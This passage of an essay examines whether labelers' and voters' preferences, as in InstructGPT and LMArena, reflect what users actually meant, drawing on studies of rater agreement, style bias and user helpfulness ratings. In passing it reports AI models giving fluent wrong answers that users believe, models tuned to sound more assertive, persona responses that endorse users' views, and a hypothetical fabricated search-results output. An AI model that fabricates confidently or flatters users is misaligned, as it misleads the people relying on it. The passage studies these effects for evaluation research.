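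The differences can be much larger for a particular kind of task. Jung and colleagues sorted the LMArena prompts into 53 categories and ranked the models in each. Some category rankings were very similar to the overall ranking (the correlation for home maintenance was above 0.93), but the correlation for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30.

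With 53 categories and dozens of models, a few large changes of rank will occur by chance, but the minimax-m1 result is too lopsided to be one of them. The overall ranking still gives such strengths little weight, because about 30% of LMArena's prompts were about programming and software, and most other subjects had much smaller shares.

The meaning of a vote also depends on the prompt. Jung and colleagues examined mathematics prompts with a definite answer and used two language models to check the responses. When one response was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still picked a winner in 56% of cases, presumably for the explanation or the style. A win on these prompts can measure accuracy or presentation, but a request for a poem has no correct answer to check.

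The length of a prompt may also affect how models rank. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) used about 55,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons to estimate how five models ranked on prompts of different lengths. As prompts got longer, some models changed places and the ranking became less certain. For long prompts, the data could no longer establish an order among several of the models. The exact lengths at which models change places deserve some caution, because the method assumes that each model's score changes linearly with prompt length, and two lines with different slopes must cross somewhere.

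Half of the InstructGPT test prompts were 49 tokens (about 37 words) or shorter. The win rates therefore mainly reflect short requests, and they are weaker evidence of how well the model serves a customer who pastes in a long contract and asks for the termination clauses.

Some organizations that publish rankings now warn readers about this. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's voting site for French-language prompts, notes that the prompts, the user population and users' decision to take part all influence the site's leaderboard. It recommends treating the positions as indicative.

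Publishing a separate win rate for each type of task would help, but it would require many more judgements. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking for SQL database queries, which make up 0.6% of Chatbot Arena prompts, would require around a million votes in total. If InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 came from about 540 judgements and extraction made up 1.9% of them, only about ten concerned extraction. A win rate from ten judgements would have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

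## Whether labelers' preferences match what users meant

The labelers who rated the answers had to guess why OpenAI's customers had written their prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler who has only read a prompt may misjudge what its author intended, and that labelers couldn't see where an output would appear. They call their training target the "inferred user intention" and write that they chose it for simplicity. The win rates are therefore evidence about users only if labelers usually infer the right intention and choose the output that fits it.

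### Four things a rating can track

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks what an AI system should follow. The candidates include a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, which can conflict. Instructions alone are a poor goal because people rarely state everything they care about. For example, King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his wish was granted literally. Following his intentions would have avoided the mistake, but people also form intentions when they lack information or reason badly. Gabriel therefore distinguishes what a person intends from what is good for that person.

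Ratings need one more distinction, because a labeler can read the prompt but not the user's mind. A labeler's preference could track any of these:

- the literal instruction, which is what the words ask for;
- the inferred intent, which is what a reader thinks the user wanted;
- the actual intent, which is what the user did want;
- the user's interests, which are what would be good for the user.

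OpenAI mainly instructed labelers to judge outputs by what they inferred the user meant. The instructions also covered users' interests to some extent, since truthfulness and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness in the final evaluation. Labelers had no way to check what users actually meant, whatever the instructions.

Even a perfect measure of what users intended would not measure what is in their interests. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) warns that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence of people's values instead of as the goal itself. It also distinguishes judging something to be good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. A labeler may correctly judge that one output is the better summary, but whether the user should prefer it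 depends on what the summary is for.

### One prompt with several good answers

One sample prompt in the InstructGPT paper is a request to look up "cowboy" on Google and give the results, but InstructGPT couldn't search the web. Suppose a labeler has to rank three outputs. Output A is an invented page of search results, with titles and links. Output B is a statement that the model can't search the web, followed by a short description of cowboys. Output C is the description alone.

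| Standard | Best output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | None | No output comes from a search, although A looks as if it does |
| Inferred intent | B or C | Most readers would guess that the user wants to know about cowboys |
| Actual intent | A, B or C | A web designer may want dummy text for a mock-up, and another user may be testing whether the model is online |
| User's interests | Usually B | It contains the information and doesn't mislead the user about where it came from |

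Under OpenAI's final instructions, B should probably rank first, because A is made up and C hides a failure. If the prompt came from the web designer, the labelers could all follow these instructions, agree with each other and still reject the output the designer needed.

The researchers invented this prompt to resemble real ones, so there is no user to ask what they meant. It is also more ambiguous than most. Another sample prompt is a question about who built the Statue of Liberty, and a correct answer would meet all four standards for nearly everybody.

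### The argument from ratings to intent

The case for treating labelers' preferences as a measure of actual intent has three premises:

1. Prompts usually contain enough information to show what the user wants.
2. Labelers usually interpret that information correctly.
3. Labelers choose the output that fits the intent they inferred, and not the one that suits their own taste or merely looks better.

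If all three hold, the output that labelers prefer will usually be the one the user would have preferred.

The three premises don't have to hold every time, but their failures accumulate. If each held for 90% of comparisons, independently of the others, all three would hold for about 73%. If labelers then matched the user's choice by chance in half of the rest, they would pick the user's preferred output in about 86% of all comparisons.

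Mismatches between labelers' preferences and what users meant pull the win rate towards 50% if they favor neither model, as random mistakes do. If they mostly favor InstructGPT, they could give it a lead even though users wouldn't prefer its outputs.

### How much a prompt reveals

Labelers marked the intent as unclear for only 7.9% of the test prompts. They also identified an explicit constraint apart from safety, such as a limit of two paragraphs, in about 26% of the reward model's training prompts. Such a constraint states part of what the user wants. Both figures support the first premise.

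But the 7.9% measures how confident readers felt, and they can be confidently wrong because they can't notice a purpose that the prompt leaves out. One sample prompt asks how to take the derivative of the sine function. The request seems clear, but one student might want only the rule for a homework problem, which takes one line, while another might want a derivation that shows why the rule is true.

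A quarter of the test prompts were 17 tokens (about 13 words) or shorter, which leaves little room for background. But length is a poor guide to clarity. The question about the Statue of Liberty, for example, is even shorter and needs no background.

Missing background affects a comparison only if it changes which output is better. Either student would prefer a correct answer of any length to a list of further questions about calculus, but they could disagree about which of two competent answers is better. The first premise is therefore much more likely to hold for the comparison with GPT-3 than for the one with the supervised baseline.

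### How well outsiders judge for users

Researchers can test the second premise by asking users and outsiders to judge the same thing. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, did this with 1,131 conversations in Chinese. The 51 users had real questions of their own, and 25 people acted as the search system and looked up the answers, because systems of the time weren't good enough at conversation. Users then rated each response and each whole conversation from 0 to 4. Groups of three outsiders read the conversations and rated them too, trying to put themselves in the user's position.

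The table shows how often users agreed with the outsiders after the researchers reduced the scale to "satisfied" (3 or 4) and "not satisfied" (0 to 2).

| Outsiders' ratings | User agreed, whole conversation | User agreed, single response |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 91% | 90% |
| Split two to one | 64% with the majority | 66% with the majority |

Outsiders were therefore good judges of the user's satisfaction when they all agreed, but when they split, the user sided with the lone dissenter about a third of the time. OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison, so nobody can tell which comparisons would have split its labelers.

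Chu and colleagues also compared preferences, which is closer to what OpenAI measured. They took pairs of conversations to which the same user had given different ratings and checked whether the outsiders' ratings put them in the same order. The order matched for 71% to 79% of these pairs, depending on the scale and how the researchers combined the ratings, and for 74% to 81% of pairs of single responses.

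Discussion made the outsiders agree with each other but barely helped them agree with users. On the full five-point scale, their agreement about whole conversations rose from a kappa of −0.13, slightly below chance, to 0.96 after they reconsidered their ratings and discussed the remaining disagreements. But their ratings still put only 71% to 73% of conversation pairs in the user's order. Labelers in OpenAI's chat room could likewise have settled on a common reading of a type of prompt that the users who wrote those prompts didn't share.

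The researchers examined 33 conversations in which the user's rating and the outsiders' differed by at least two points. In 29 of them, the user was less satisfied than the outsiders, which suggests that outsiders tend to overlook reasons for dissatisfaction rather than imagine them. Eight of these users thought the responses were too short to be useful, and three thought they were too long. Two complained that the system had been slow, which is easy to miss when reading a transcript.

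The study differs from OpenAI's in that its participants were students and staff at a university who were looking for information, and human helpers wrote the responses. The outsiders also saw the user's follow-up messages, which gave them more evidence of intent than a single prompt would. But they rated responses to different questions, which is probably harder than comparing outputs for the same prompt, as OpenAI's labelers did.

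Outsiders were worse at judging how much somebody had enjoyed a conversation. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya et al., 2025), crowdworkers talked to GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B about either an emotional experience or an assigned topic. They rated how much they liked the conversation and how closely the model's style matched their own. For 96 of the 314 conversations, three outsiders answered the same questions as if they were the user.

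Users' and outsiders' ratings of liking correlated at 0.14 for emotional conversations and 0.35 for informational ones, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. Their ratings of similarity of style correlated at −0.28 for emotional conversations and 0.01 for informational ones. In one conversation about taxes, the user wrote rather formally and the model replied with phrases like "cutting it close, huh?" The user rated the similarity 2 out of 5, but the outsiders' average was 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed having to adapt to the model, while the outsiders noticed that the two styles had converged by the end.

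These correlations are imprecise. With 50 emotional conversations, a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with anything from slightly below zero to about 0.4. The outsiders also disagreed with one another, so their average couldn't have matched the users' ratings closely. The study left out conversations with a practical task, although such tasks made up much of what OpenAI's customers wanted. Its results are a reason for caution about labelers' ratings where tone matters, as in the sample prompt in which someone tells an assistant that they are feeling down.

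In *Authors Should Annotate*, Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested how well others could identify chatbot users' feelings and motives. They used a commercial chatbot that asks its users short multiple-choice questions during a conversation. For example, it asked one user who wanted to make a blanket whether the motive was relaxation, a gift, personal use or curiosity. The researchers then showed 1,962 such questions, with the conversations, to crowdworkers and language models, and 300 of them to hand-picked experts. Crowdworkers chose the user's answer 33% of the time, and experts and language models about 42% to 43%, compared with 25% for guessing. When three experts agreed, they were right 63% of the time, but they agreed on only 46 questions.

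Even careful readers therefore know little about why somebody wrote a message. However, Ma and colleagues had reason to hope for this result, since some of them belong to the company that runs the chatbot and offers labelling by message writers as a service. The four options could also overlap, because a person may make a blanket both to relax and to give as a gift. And a labeler seldom needs to know the motive, because clear instructions for making a blanket are better than confused ones whoever the blanket is for.

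None of these three studies had a prompt's author and an outsider choose between the same two model outputs, the comparison that would test InstructGPT's win rates most directly. OpenAI could have run it by asking some customers to rank the outputs for their own prompts and checking how often labelers agreed with them. The customers would also have needed to rank some outputs twice, because labelers can't be expected to predict a choice that the customer wouldn't repeat.

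The available evidence suggests that raters can judge fairly well whether a response satisfied the user, but are bad at judging the user's private feelings and motives. Most of the InstructGPT test depended on judging satisfaction.

### Whether labelers choose by intent or by style

A labeler can understand a prompt and still choose the wrong output, for example because it sounds more confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what crowdworkers notice when they judge news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. As a check, some pairs of outputs included one that the same model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated that output lower more than 97% of the time.

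This is good evidence for the third premise when one output ignores the request, as GPT-3's often did.

The evidence is less reassuring when both outputs attempt the task. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error, and the researchers estimated how much each kind lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less, even though either can ruin a summary. Raters probably missed many of them, since checking a fact takes more effort than spotting a refusal.

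In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. Crowdworkers rated 1,500 of these outputs, and the researchers checked 300 of them for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more in assertive outputs. By the researchers' count, cautious outputs contained fewer factual errors than normal ones, partly because they tended to be shorter, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious outputs contained more.

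More assertive outputs also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may naturally sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't show that confidence raised the scores. The researchers concede that their own labels weren't a strictly unbiased standard. The crowdworkers had less guidance than OpenAI's labelers, and the researchers suggest that a trained and well-paid group might do better.

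OpenAI told its labelers to reward epistemic humility, so they may have had the opposite bias and favored caution too much. Either way, an answer's wording would have affected its rating separately from its content.

Hosking and colleagues also give preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere trained on preference scores with a different method. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

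OpenAI's own results include a small example of labelers' preferences diverging from truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that models tend to answer by repeating falsehoods. Human raters generally found the models trained with PPO somewhat more truthful and informative than GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3B InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Labelers preferred this small model's outputs to those of the 175B GPT-3, but that preference is not evidence that it was more accurate.

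If labelers sometimes chose by style, the win rates could overstate how often users would prefer InstructGPT. Suppose that on 70% of prompts labelers chose the output the user would have preferred, and on the other 30% they chose by style, which always favored InstructGPT. A 73.4% win rate over the supervised baseline would then mean that users preferred InstructGPT on only 62% of the prompts where style didn't decide the choice, because 0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 ≈ 0.734. The same correction lowers the 85% win rate over GPT-3 to 79%. These assumptions are deliberately harsh, and InstructGPT still wins both comparisons, but its lead over the baseline shrinks by nearly half, from 23 points above 50% to 12.

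### When a preferred answer isn't a useful one

Replacing labelers with users would remove the guesswork about intent, but users can also misjudge what helps them. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* as part of HALIE, a framework for measuring how people work with language models. They gave each of 350 crowdworkers one of five crosswords and one of four models to consult by chat. After about half an hour on the puzzle, the crowdworkers rated how helpful the model had been. The researchers counted how many letters each person had filled in correctly.

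| Model | Helpfulness, out of 5 | Letters correct |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, tuned to follow instructions | 3.14 | 63% |
| text-babbage-001, a smaller model tuned the same way | 2.27 | 47% |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo, from AI21 Labs | 2.20 | 56% |
| davinci, the original GPT-3 | 1.92 | 55% |

Overall, the model users rated most helpful was also the one they solved the most with. But they rated text-babbage-001 at least as helpful as the two untuned models, although people who used it solved the least. On one *New York Times* puzzle, users also found text-davinci-001 more helpful than the other models, although they solved significantly less with it.

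Lee and colleagues suspect that the tuned models gave wrong answers so fluently that people believed them. When one user asked who won the 2018 World Cup, text-babbage-001 answered the United States, but France had won. The reversal for text-davinci-001 occurred on only one of the five puzzles, however. People may also reasonably judge an AI's help by more than how many letters they get right. One player remarked that the task might be less fun if the AI gave all the answers.

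The crossword experiment shows a weakness in users' ratings, however the model was trained. It isn't evidence about RLHF, because the researchers describe the model, text-davinci-001, as instruction-tuned, and according to Dubois and colleagues, OpenAI didn't train it with PPO.

Emotional support is a harder case, because an answer can give people what they want and still be bad for them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post as itself, as a close friend and as a therapist, for a total of nearly 9,000 responses. They scored how much each response soothed the poster, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the poster's view of what had happened and who was to blame.

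The friend and therapist personas were both more soothing than the default. The friend endorsed the writer's view more and offered fewer alternatives, while the therapist did the reverse. But ordinary raters found the two personas about equally helpful and desirable. In a separate check, the majority of ordinary raters noticed only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. They correctly judged 86% of the responses that had no endorsement.

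An endorsement may be correct, since the person's account may be accurate. Chi and colleagues didn't follow the writers to see whether the friendlier responses made anything worse, and the raters hadn't written the posts. The study does show that a clear difference in how a model treats people can leave preference ratings almost unchanged. The writers might be even less likely to object, since few people would mark down an answer for saying they were right.

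Users' ratings can also be unstable, but they are still the best evidence of what a user meant. They are less reliable for judging whether an answer is true, since people often ask because they don't know the answer.

### Asking the people who wrote the prompts

Asking users can cost less than asking outsiders. In the chatbot experiment, Ma and colleagues paid users 8 cents for an answer that took about ten seconds. A crowdworker's answer took 18 seconds and cost 17 cents. An expert's would have taken 34 seconds and cost about 19 cents, at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. Outsiders had to read the conversation from the beginning, which users had already done. Users completed 84% of the surveys they saw.

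These savings might not carry over to comparisons like OpenAI's, because clicking one of four short options is much quicker than reading and ranking several long outputs. Payment also attracted people who sent messages just to receive questions, and the researchers removed several thousand users for this and other reasons, such as being outside the United States. They also excluded sensitive conversations, where outsiders may be least able to guess what a user needs.

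A company can also collect comparisons without paying for them. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. The difficulty is that some users click at random, and the company can't check their choices against a known right answer because every prompt is different. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two responses from models of different strength and watching how often each user picks the stronger one. For user j, they assume that

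P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η_j (μ − 1/2)

μ is the stronger model's win rate among fully attentive users, and η_j measures user j's attention from 0 (tossing a coin) to 1 (choosing as attentively as possible). If μ is 70%, a user with η_j = 1 picks the stronger model 70% of the time, a user with η_j = 0 picks it 50% of the time, and a user with η_j = 0.5 picks it 60% of the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attention from past choices, and the company trains only on the choices of users whose estimated attention is high.

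The method needs an outside estimate of μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 60%, or paying very little attention (η = 0.2) if μ is 100%. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples to estimate μ, which brings back a small amount of third-party judgement.

It also needs a fair number of choices from each person. If μ is 70% and the company keeps anyone who picks the stronger model at least 12 times out of 20, it would drop about 11% of the attentive users and keep about 25% of those who click at random.

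A bigger problem for measuring intent is that the filter can't distinguish unusual preferences from carelessness. A user who wants short answers might have good reasons to choose the weaker model half the time, but their ratings would look the same as random choices. The basic version of the method assumes that the stronger model's average win rate is the same for every user. When it isn't, the researchers propose grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account. Without such a correction, the filter removes some of the users whose wishes an outsider would be most likely to misread.

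### Stating the goal and measuring success

The easiest remedy is to tell raters whose preference to report. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators produced better labels when told to consider the writer's viewpoint. OpenAI similarly asked GPT-4's evaluators which response the user would have wanted. But the outsiders in the studies of conversational search and of style were also told to put themselves in the user's place, and they still misjudged many users. Such instructions can keep labelers from substituting their own taste, but labelers still have to guess at any purpose the prompt leaves out.

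A customer could supply that purpose in a sentence, such as "this is for a text message", which would help with the first two premises. Writing this takes some effort and may reveal private information, and customers who are only experimenting may not have a settled purpose.

Where a task has a measurable result, researchers can count successes instead of asking for preferences. Lee and colleagues did this with quizzes and crosswords. People using text-davinci-001 answered 69% of the quiz questions correctly, compared with 48% for people using the original GPT-3, and they needed fewer messages. On nutrition questions, text-babbage-001 was the least accurate model when it answered alone, yet people did as well with it as with any other model. Researchers would not have predicted this from labelers' ratings of its outputs or from an ordinary benchmark.

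Such tests take a lot of participants' time. The crossword experiment took about 175 hours, at half an hour per participant, to compare four models on a single activity. These tests also don't suit open-ended writing, the most common request from OpenAI's customers, because it usually has no outcome that can be counted.

A measure of success can also favor someone other than the user. Ma and colleagues used their users' answers to improve the chatbot's product recommendations, and measured success by how often people clicked on them. The click rate was about 7.5%, compared with 1.4% for an ordinary advertising system. The company benefits from those clicks, but as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out, a person can click on a link without gaining anything from it.
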